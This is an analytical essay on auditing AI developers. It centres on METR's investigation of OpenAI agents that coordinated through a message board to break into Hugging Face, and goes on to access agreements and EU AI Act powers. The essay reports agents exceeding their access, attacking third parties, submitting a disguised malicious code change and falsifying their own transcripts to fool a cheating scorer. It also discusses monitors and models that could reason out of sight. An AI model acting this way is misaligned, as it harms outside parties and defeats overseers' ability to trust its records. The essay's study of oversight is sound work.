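The originally planned two-day visit ran from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board, which had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The copy arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had put the datasets together or what was missing.

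On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They also offered to go ahead with the data they had, if they could describe its limits clearly. OpenAI chose this faster option, saying it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct everything they had asked for, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

During the second visit, OpenAI explained how it had selected the transcripts, which by then numbered about 285. It had searched for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. Such a search favours agents that were already breaking in, and is likely to miss an agent that spent days organising others or working on the project that the attack grew out of.

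To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators found authors for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found authors for six. It then sampled 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and found authors for 25% of those. Since the search would have missed some authors, METR estimates that the 285 transcripts contain roughly 30% of the activity.

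OpenAI reported this result on 12 August and invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August, which brought their visits to six days in total. It gave them 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the main model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. It had selected them with a simple search for any ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. The new set partly overlapped with the old one, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

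The new search was better because it did not depend on anyone's idea of what an attack looks like. It included the transcript of every agent that had used the board, whether or not the agent had attacked Hugging Face. An outsider can also understand this rule and judge what it would leave out. METR could publish the rule in full, but had to omit some of the earlier indicators because they named third parties.

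OpenAI's description of the first search seems inconsistent with its results. The description includes the board's address among the indicators. If a transcript had needed to match only one indicator, the first search should have found nearly everything that the second did, but it produced about a quarter as many transcripts. Perhaps OpenAI required several matches or searched only some of its records. The investigators discovered by sampling that transcripts were missing, but an auditor who relied on the description would have expected a far more complete dataset than they received.

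Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during the third visit. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts and that a single agent had coordinated much of the work. They also came to understand how the agents' projects fitted together. The extra records were only part of the reason. The team also had more time and better tools, and one of its earlier searches for deception had missed the falsified passages. But if the work had ended on 31 July as planned, the investigators would have had accurate transcripts and a much poorer understanding of what the agents were trying to do.

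### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their test with the larger dataset. They again drew 100 messages at random, this time all from 7 to 13 July, and left out the fragments of files. For each message, an AI agent searched every transcript for the exact action that had written it. If the search failed, the agent had to try again using other methods.

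It found the action for 93 of the messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message, but not the action. In some of these cases the transcript broke off before the message appeared, and in others the system had reset the agent's container (the isolated environment in which it ran) and erased part of the record. One message could not be traced at all. (METR's breakdown of the six cases adds up to seven, perhaps because it counts a message from a background script twice.)

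METR could match 99 of the 100 messages to an agent, so it believes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. It believes that it has a record of only "a bit over 90%" of that activity, because many of the agents' transcripts have gaps.

A sample of 100 may seem small for a board with tens of thousands of messages, but the total hardly matters so long as it is much larger than the sample. Suppose that a share p of the items on a list is missing from the auditor's evidence. The chance that a randomly chosen item is present is 1 − p, and the chance that n such items are all present is (1 − p)^n. If the auditor finds that none is missing, the question is how large p could be before this result would be very unlikely. Taking "very unlikely" to mean a probability of 5%, the auditor solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and gets:

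p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor traces 100 items without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the missing share is about 3%. The auditor would need to trace 299 items without a failure to lower that bound to 1%.

The formula does not apply directly to METR's result, because one message had no identifiable author. With one failure in 100, the upper bound is about 4.7%, so the sample narrowly supports the claim that the dataset covers the authors of more than 95% of the messages. "Well over 95%" is a reasonable best estimate but slightly too strong as a guarantee. The search did not find the exact action for seven messages, which gives an upper bound of almost 13%, so the true coverage of actions could be somewhat below 90%. These are minor concerns given that the previous dataset contained only about 30% of the activity.

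The calculation also assumes that the search makes no mistakes. OpenAI found twice as many authors as the investigators had in the first sample, so a failed search does not prove that a record is missing. An AI agent told to keep trying will miss fewer authors, but it may also be more likely to accept a wrong match, which only a person checking the matches can detect.

### When the list itself is incomplete

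The formula applies only to the list from which the sample was drawn. The auditor cannot draw an item that was never on the list, however large the sample. Suppose the list covers a share c of everything relevant, and at most a share m of the listed items is missing from the evidence. If the evidence contains nothing from outside the list, the missing share of the whole could be as high as 1 − c(1 − m). When m is 3%, that is about 8% if c is 95%, and more than half if c is 50%. An auditor who does not know c cannot put any useful limit on what is missing.

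The investigators' list was one storage area in Artifactory. Agents had also left messages in other parts of Artifactory and on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages in Artifactory during the period. METR thought this estimate was consistent with what it had seen but did not check it carefully. METR's scans of the transcripts suggested that only a small minority of the communication happened elsewhere, but OpenAI had chosen most of those transcripts because the agents used the main board. If some agents communicated only in other places, the scans would probably have missed them.

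The same problem affects the test of the 100 messages. OpenAI found the transcripts by searching for the board's address, and the investigators checked them against messages from that board. This is a good way to detect a lost or withheld transcript, because its messages would still be on the board but would match no transcript in the dataset. The check cannot detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. METR's conclusions about what happened on the board are therefore better supported than its conclusions about who took part in the attack. METR seems aware of this, since it says it cannot rule out that a small fraction of the activity came from models other than the two it identified.

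For the first 11 days of the agreed period, the investigators had no list. They saw one transcript and no messages from before 7 July. OpenAI attested that replacing Artifactory with a fresh copy on 6 July had erased the earlier message board, and that the investigators were not missing any critical steps from this period. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company preserved the old copy's storage when it took that copy offline on 5 July. If the earlier messages survived there, an auditor could have asked for them and run the same test on those days.

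### How financial auditors look for missing entries

Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem by testing a company's books in both directions. To check that a recorded sale really happened, the auditor starts with the entry in the books and looks for the order or delivery note behind it, which is called vouching. To check that the books are complete, the auditor starts with a document from outside them, such as a supplier's statement, and looks for the matching entry, which is called tracing. If a company has left a debt out of its books, vouching every recorded debt won't reveal it, but tracing from the supplier's statement can.

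The investigators' test was a form of tracing. They started with the messages and looked for the matching actions in the transcripts, just as an auditor starts with a supplier's statements and looks for the matching entries in the books. If they had started with the transcripts and looked for matching messages, they would have confirmed that the transcripts were accurate but learned nothing about missing transcripts.

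A supplier's statement is good evidence because the company being audited did not write it. Where possible, the auditor also gets it directly from the supplier, so that the company cannot change it. The message board met only the first condition, because the agents wrote the messages for their own purposes but OpenAI made the copy and handed it over. Of the roughly 20 million entries in the storage area, the investigators worked directly with only the 1.2 million that began with "zz", the prefix that agents gave their messages. They examined the rest with the help of an OpenAI researcher and concluded that it did not contain deliberate communication.

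Hugging Face's records would have been closer to a statement straight from the supplier. They had already proved useful before the investigators arrived. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in. It also reported that its investigation had found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system. Both companies could then be fairly confident that they were looking at the same incident, because each had found the evidence separately.

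An auditor could use such records to test whether the evidence is complete. With Hugging Face's permission, the auditor would draw a random sample of hostile requests from its logs and try to trace each one to a transcript. This would reveal attackers that had never used the message board. Tracing requests would be slower than tracing messages, which often carried the author's name, and harder because the agents sent some of their requests through other companies' systems. The test would also miss attacks on anyone else. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents accessed some other third parties' environments, so an auditor would need those parties' records as well.

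### Records that the agents altered

The agents had changed some of the transcripts that recorded their own behaviour, whereas in most audits the worry is that the company might have changed the records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made a command appear to return a false result. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and they were looking for ways to fool it. All the examples found were small and obvious tests. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but they could not rule them out. The figure of 96 is probably too low, since the AI scan behind it missed some falsified results that the investigators found by other means.

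Tracing messages does not detect this kind of tampering, because a transcript can be present and still be false. The investigators detected it from other evidence the agents had left. To falsify a result, an agent first had to run commands that appeared in its transcript. The agents also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, in which they often described what they were doing. An investigator could compare an agent's stated plan with the recorded result and see that something was wrong. This comparison may not remain possible, as Greenblatt expects that future models may do most of their reasoning in internal activations instead of words.

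The message board might have been altered too. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. But by 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. An agent could therefore have changed the list the investigators later sampled from. METR thinks this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it, but it had no transcripts from 19 July and did not check. Brundage and colleagues require tamper-evident logs only at their highest level of assurance, which they consider years away. This case suggests that auditors of AI agents need such logs much sooner, at least for the agents' own records.

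### What rested on OpenAI's word

The investigators had to take some things on trust, and METR's report marks many of them with phrases such as "OpenAI stated" or "OpenAI attested". Some of these statements have much more support than others. OpenAI attested, for example, that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, and their tracing test further supports the claim to some extent. If OpenAI had cut many passages in which agents wrote messages, the test would have found many messages with no matching action, but it would not have revealed cuts to the agents' reasoning.

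The statement that nothing critical was missing from 26 June to 6 July had almost no support of this kind. The investigators would have seen the same single transcript even if it were false. OpenAI's statement that only about a quarter of the attack messages led to an author in the first dataset is much easier to believe, because it reflected badly on the dataset OpenAI had supplied and the investigators' own smaller sample supported it.

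### Analysis by the developer's own model

Complete records are of limited use to an auditor who cannot read them. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and three people could read only a small part of them in six days. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search, classify and summarise the material, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. Perrigo reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026) that the investigators warned this reliance could weaken the investigation.

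The model made serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of a chart for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

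This created a second selection problem, because OpenAI had already chosen which transcripts to hand over, and its model then chose most of the passages that the investigators read. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also carried out the tracing test, even though it had taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Greenblatt adds that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage. Ordinary error seems more likely, but an investigator who sees only the model's summary would find error and sabotage about equally hard to detect.

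The investigators also needed OpenAI's help to use the model. The model's filters against hacking got in the way until OpenAI provided a version without them. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If OpenAI had refused, the investigators would have examined far less of the evidence they had.

An auditor could reduce this dependence by having another company's model analyse the same transcripts. But the developer would have to let confidential material leave its systems or allow a rival's model inside them, and it might well refuse both. An easier check is to plant known examples. Suppose the auditor hid 50 falsified results among the transcripts, and the developer's model found 40 of them. If the planted examples were about as hard to spot as the real ones, the model would be finding roughly 80% of the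 cases, and a count of 96 would suggest a true total of about 120.

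## What may a developer keep from an auditor?

A developer may have good reasons for refusing to let confidential transcripts leave its systems, or for withholding its training methods or its lawyers' advice. But a developer with something to hide can give the same reasons. A good reason to keep a fact out of a published report is often a poor reason to keep it from the auditor, so it helps to ask what each reason justifies.

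### Why developers withhold evidence

A model's weights are probably the most dangerous thing for a developer to lose, because the developer can't get a stolen copy back. Every extra person or computer with access to the weights gives an attacker another way to steal them.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside evaluation: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login credentials, and access that persists when it should have ended. It rates each risk for six types of access, from simple queries to the developer's computing infrastructure. The paper, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues want more outside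 evaluation and argue that developers restrict access partly because nobody has mapped these risks properly.

Trade secrets are in one respect harder to protect than model weights, because a training method that took a team a year to discover may fit in a paragraph, and an auditor who has read it cannot forget it. American law also protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so limiting its circulation is an ordinary part of a company lawyer's job.

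Some of the evidence consists of customers' conversations with a model, which may contain medical records or business plans, and the customers never agreed to an audit. Other evidence is dangerous, such as a working jailbreak or a transcript in which a model gives useful advice about a pathogen. An auditor checking a claim about biological weapons may need to read that transcript, but most of the auditor's colleagues do not need to.

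Finally, an assessor may work for several competitors. METR has dealt with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its staff could damage any of them with a careless remark. METR described its precautions in February 2026. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on that model see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions. METR warns them about betting on prediction markets and about the names of calendar events, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms. It also warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because people could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

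These precautions can keep the public from learning about problems. METR tells its staff to comment on developers using only public information, so a researcher who learns something troubling in private cannot freely disclose it.

### METR's security incidents

Developers also have reason to worry about assessors' computers. In August 2026 METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring, which it considered near-misses.

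The first began in March, when a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug in the AI-written software silently disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its key to a developer's models, which the agent supplied. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations use so much computing power that heavy use looked normal, and because the key had no spending limit.

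In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their credentials. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models but also held some sensitive model data, a category that covers unreleased models and hidden reasoning. The hackers tried this entry point but apparently didn't find the flaw that would have let them in. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it to METR.

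METR investigated both incidents with its security consultants and believes that nobody obtained sensitive information. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems. The May incident is still awkward because some sensitive transcripts had ended up in the wrong database, even though METR had described its controls on such transcripts only three months earlier.

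Both failures happened on computers that METR or its staff controlled. If the transcripts had stayed on the developer's systems, METR's mistake in May would not have put them at risk. The incidents are therefore a good argument for controlling where an auditor works, but a much weaker one for limiting what the auditor may read. Evidence isn't perfectly safe with the developer either. In July, OpenAI's own agents compromised part of its infrastructure.

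### Withholding from the auditor and from the public

Suppose a developer's tests show that a model sometimes disables its own monitoring. If the developer shows the auditor this result but removes it from the published report, readers have to trust the auditor's judgement, but the auditor's conclusion still takes the result into account. If the developer also withholds it from the auditor, the conclusion may be wrong. The auditor can report that some evidence was missing, but can't tell readers whether it would have changed the conclusion.

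METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, shows what an assessor can do after reading the full text. METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria:

1. *Scope*: what kind of material did Anthropic redact, and how much?
2. *Justification*: does METR agree with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly?
3. *Balance*: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
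4. *Materiality*: do any of them bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic made five redactions. It attributed four to the protection of intellectual property, and METR broadly agreed, although one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information that was not intellectual property. Anthropic made the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label. METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

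Readers could not have worked this out from the public version. An auditor has to read a passage to judge whether it is material, so a developer that hides a passage also loses the chance to have an outsider confirm that it was unimportant.

The four criteria apply only to passages that Anthropic marked as redacted. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not review whether each answer belonged in the report. These answers seem to have mattered more than the redactions. For example, METR had criticised the lack of information about a scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking, but it downgraded the issue from significant to minor after Anthropic explained the results and the human checks. METR dropped another criticism entirely.

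In a less flattering answer, Anthropic told METR that its own SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems, which had probably inflated Opus 4.6's score. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The answer made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Without the private answers, METR's review would have been harsher in some places and too generous in others.

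A later case shows how an auditor can help readers who have only the public version. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but only someone who had read both versions could tell how much uncertainty it left out.

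Withholding information from the public can still do serious damage, particularly if it covers the auditor's conclusions as well as the evidence, because readers could make some use of the conclusions even without the evidence. For instance, Transluce will not be able to share its results about OpenAI's internal-only models with the public, according to thezvi.

### When the trade secret decides the question

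A person familiar with the negotiations between developers and evaluators told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. In its report on Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because its training and capabilities were so similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The strength of that argument depends on how much the training changed, which competitors would also want to know.

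Anthropic told METR about the changes privately. From this information and its own measurements, METR concluded that the changes might be too large for the predecessor's good behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR classed this as a minor issue and still agreed that the overall risk was very low. But an assessor without the information would have had only Anthropic's word on whether the comparison was sound.

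A model's architecture, the design of its network, could matter even more. A typical language model computes each word through a fixed number of layers, so to reason through a long series of steps, it largely has to write them down, where a monitor can read them. A different design might feed the model's internal activations back into the next step. The model could then reason at length without writing anything, and the monitor would be much less useful.

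Anthropic relied on a claim of this kind for Opus 4.6. It argued that the model's limited ability to reason opaquely and to carry out complex long-term plans would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under Anthropic's security and monitoring. METR agreed, though it found significant problems with the analysis. For a future model, whether the claim is still true might depend on a single fact about the architecture.

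An auditor may not need to see a model's whole design. It might be enough to know whether the model can carry long reasoning from one step to the next by any route other than text. The developer could answer this, and let the auditor inspect the relevant code, without revealing the number of layers or how it made training cheaper. If the developer refused to do even that, the auditor could hardly rely on the model's written reasoning as a safeguard.

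### How privilege could cover an incident report

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. People would be less frank with their lawyers if an opponent could later read what they said. American law separately protects "work product", material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

Suppose a developer's AI agents break into another company's systems. The developer can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so its lawyers hire a security firm to find out what went wrong. The firm interviews engineers, identifies the faulty safeguard and sends the lawyers a report. The report could be the best account of the incident ever written, but the developer may have a legal basis for keeping it secret.

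A developer that hires a firm through its lawyers may still have to disclose the firm's report. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One tried to withhold a report its lawyers had directed the security firm Mandiant to write. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because Mandiant would have written much the same report without a lawsuit. The retailer Target ran two investigations after its own breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one to help its lawyers. In 2015 a court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the disputed material from the second.

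Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that a monitor was switched off, the conversation may be privileged, but the monitor's logs are not, and the engineer can still tell an auditor what happened. So an auditor should ask for the logs and for the incident records that engineers write in the normal course of their work. A developer that wanted to cooperate could follow Target's example and commission a separate, unprivileged investigation to show the auditor.

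Developers have a real reason not to show auditors the privileged report itself. A company that shares legal advice with an outsider generally gives up the privilege, and its opponents in court may then be able to demand the same document. The protection for work product, which is material prepared in anticipation of litigation, is harder to lose. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Dow Chemical had not lost this protection by showing documents to its financial auditor, Deloitte, because Deloitte was not a potential adversary and Dow could expect it to keep the documents confidential. A court might not apply the same reasoning to an AI auditor who intends to publish, so a cautious lawyer could still advise against sharing.

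### Anthropic's agreement with METR

The agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 gives an auditor unusually broad access while keeping a few subjects closed. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to a Ukrainian report on the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks, but the comparison is only partly apt because a bank does not choose its examiners.

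The closed subjects are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, but news reports differ on whether METR may see them. NDTV describes them as off limits. A shorter CNA item mentions them only as subjects that Anthropic can redact from METR's publications. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes them as both off limits and open to redaction, which seems the most likely reading. METR's staff might still come across such information during their work, and Anthropic would then want to keep it from being published.

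Each exclusion limits what METR can check, whereas if Anthropic could only redact these subjects, METR could still take them into account in its conclusions. Without customer data, METR cannot read real conversations to see how well the safeguards work, although it may be able to use statistics or internal examples. It can investigate an incident without privileged information, but it cannot read the analysis that Anthropic's lawyers commissioned. If it cannot see the architecture, it may have to rely on Anthropic's word about whether a model can reason out of sight.

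METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions within narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. In its statement on the agreement, METR promises that its report "will openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

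This right is useful because a company that abuses its power to redact risks a public complaint from an assessor who knows what the passage contained. METR has fewer ways to challenge an exclusion. It can report that the architecture was off limits, but it may not know enough to say that the restriction concealed something important.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. Those on the top tier, which includes METR, have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

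SecureBio is on the lowest tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. Developers have their best case for controlling what evaluators publish when the subject is chemical and biological weapons. The need to protect hazardous details justifies redactions, but does not by itself justify a veto over the whole review. Anthropic already accepts more limited control over what METR publishes, and the same arrangement would deal with this danger.

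OpenAI's terms are harder to compare. Its embedded assessments are shorter and narrower, but thezvi reports that OpenAI lists source code among the resources assessors may receive. Source code can reveal a good deal about a model's architecture, so OpenAI may be willing to show some assessors, for a specific purpose, a kind of information that Anthropic keeps from METR.

### Ways to protect a secret without refusing access

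The simplest alternative to refusing access is to have the auditor work on the developer's premises, using a computer the developer controls. The computer can block copying and record which files the auditor opens, and the developer can switch off access on an agreed date. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar principles, including need-to-know access, time limits, and giving each evaluator no more access than the work requires. These controls would have prevented much of the danger in METR's May incident.

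A log of the files an auditor opens and the searches they run can show the developer which problems the auditor has noticed. Managers could use it to prepare their answers or warn staff. One remedy would be to let only the developer's security team see the log, and only when there are signs of a leak.

Confidential computing can protect both the developer's and the auditor's secrets during a test. It uses processors that encrypt data in memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The developer supplies the model's weights and the auditor supplies the test questions, both encrypted. The processor then computes a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. Both sides release the keys to their data only after checking that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed to run. The auditor receives the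 scores without seeing the weights, and the developer cannot train the model to answer the questions because it cannot read them.

This works best for a fixed test with a well-defined result. It is little help to an auditor who needs to browse internal messages. It also does not prove that customers are using the tested model, unless the developer runs its public service on similar hardware and publishes matching fingerprints. Researchers have repeatedly defeated such protections, often with physical access to the machine, which a developer testing its own model would have.

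If the developer cannot show the auditor some evidence at all, the two sides could appoint an intermediary they both trust. A government institute might inspect the architecture and answer the auditor's question about hidden reasoning. A neutral lawyer could check whether documents are privileged, as court-appointed lawyers sometimes do in litigation. The auditor would have to rely on the intermediary's competence, and would learn only the answers to the questions it thought to ask.

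METR has already used a more modest method, a list of questions that it calls an "assurance checklist". When it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025, METR asked the company to confirm assumptions that its assessment depended on. It could not publish the responses at the time. METR also used a checklist in its evaluation of GPT-5. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later said that the public version left out some of the checklist's details and wording, but that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions. He considered this sort of review by the developer reasonable for a report that was not meant as robust formal oversight. A checklist lets the developer disclose very little, but the auditor has to rely on the developer's word.

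The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, contains a more demanding compromise called "managed access". A member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a "challenge inspection" of a site there. The site might be an innocent chemical plant with trade secrets or a military base with military secrets. To protect these secrets, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number or percentage of the buildings, which they choose.

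In return, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

An AI audit could adopt the same bargain. A developer that withheld a model's architecture would have to offer other evidence that the model could not carry out hidden reasoning. A developer with thousands of sensitive incident records could limit how many the auditor read, but the auditor would choose which ones. Anthropic's published terms do not appear to include a general duty to provide substitute evidence for the excluded subjects. Adding one would probably strengthen METR's conclusions more than a further right to complain about redactions would.

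The comparison has limits. Chemical inspectors often know what they are looking for, and a test can show whether a banned substance is present, but an AI auditor may not know which hidden detail matters until they see it. Managed access also has little record of use in challenge inspections, the setting it was designed for. States have rehearsed these inspections, but no member state appears to have requested a real one.

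## Which laws give auditors and inspectors a right of access?

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention agrees to admit inspectors, whereas AI developers have mostly admitted auditors only by contract. By December 2026, two laws had begun to change this. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand access to a model, and an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028.

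Five questions help in comparing these laws: who can demand access, what they can see, what triggers the right, how quickly the company must comply, and what happens if it refuses. Besides AI laws, the table covers British company law, American drug law, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms.

| Law | Who may demand access | To what | Trigger | Time allowed | Penalty for refusal |
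|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The European Commission | Documents and information | A check on compliance, or a justified request from the Commission's scientific panel | Set in each request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission, or experts it appoints | The model, including source code | Information under Article 91 is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Set in each request | The same |
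| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | An auditor the platform hires | Relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | An audit at least once a year | No fixed period, but help must be timely | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | An annual audit from 2028 | None stated | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for failing to have the required audit |
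| UK Companies Act 2006 | The company's auditor | Books and accounts, and explanations from staff | Appointment as auditor | Books at all times, answers without delay | A small criminal fine |
| US drug law | Government inspectors | Factories and, for prescription drugs, most records | None needed | Reasonable times | The drug becomes illegal to sell |

### The European Commission's powers over AI models

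The Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Before then, European officials relied on developers to grant access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model.

The simplest of the new powers is the power to request information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may ask for the documents that the Act requires developers to prepare, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

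Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office examine the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from the European Commission's panel of independent scientists can start such an investigation. The Office must first consult a board of national representatives, but it doesn't need the developer's consent. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to examine the model. Article 92 gives no right of access to an auditor without such an appointment, so METR could not use it to gain access to a company that had turned it away.

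Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, says those means could include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. An evaluator may receive everything that the developer's employees have, and possibly more. On paper, this access at least matches the highest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed, and it would allow the kind of intervention that Apollo Research wants for testing models that recognise when they are being tested.

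The developer must also ensure that technical or other constraints do not materially impede the evaluation. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the Commission could perhaps have ordered OpenAI to make the encrypted main model usable again, although OpenAI might have argued that the Act did not apply to an unreleased model. The Commission may also require a developer to disable any logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation.

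Under the implementing rules, access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so a developer could object to a demand for model weights if a programming interface would be enough. The rules set no standard deadline. A developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before its deadline expires, and the Commission must then consider whether the extension would harm its investigation.

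Developers can raise concerns about an appointed expert's independence or competence, but they can't veto the appointment. The Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, which matters because few people have examined a frontier model without an agreement with its developer.

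### Penalties and gaps in the EU rules

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide information or access. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer that preferred a fine to an inspection could therefore withhold its evidence for some time.

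In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. But it needs both preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A refusal to grant access might count as evidence of a breach, but it probably would not establish the risk by itself, since the Commission may want access because it does not yet know how dangerous the model is.

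The three articles and the implementing rules do not give the Commission power to interview employees. The AI Office can invite a developer to a "structured dialogue" about its internal tests and safeguards, but the developer seems free to choose who attends. The rules also do not specifically address a developer that grants access and later withdraws it. Withdrawing access before the evaluation is complete would presumably count as failing to provide it, but no court has decided this.

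### The first information requests

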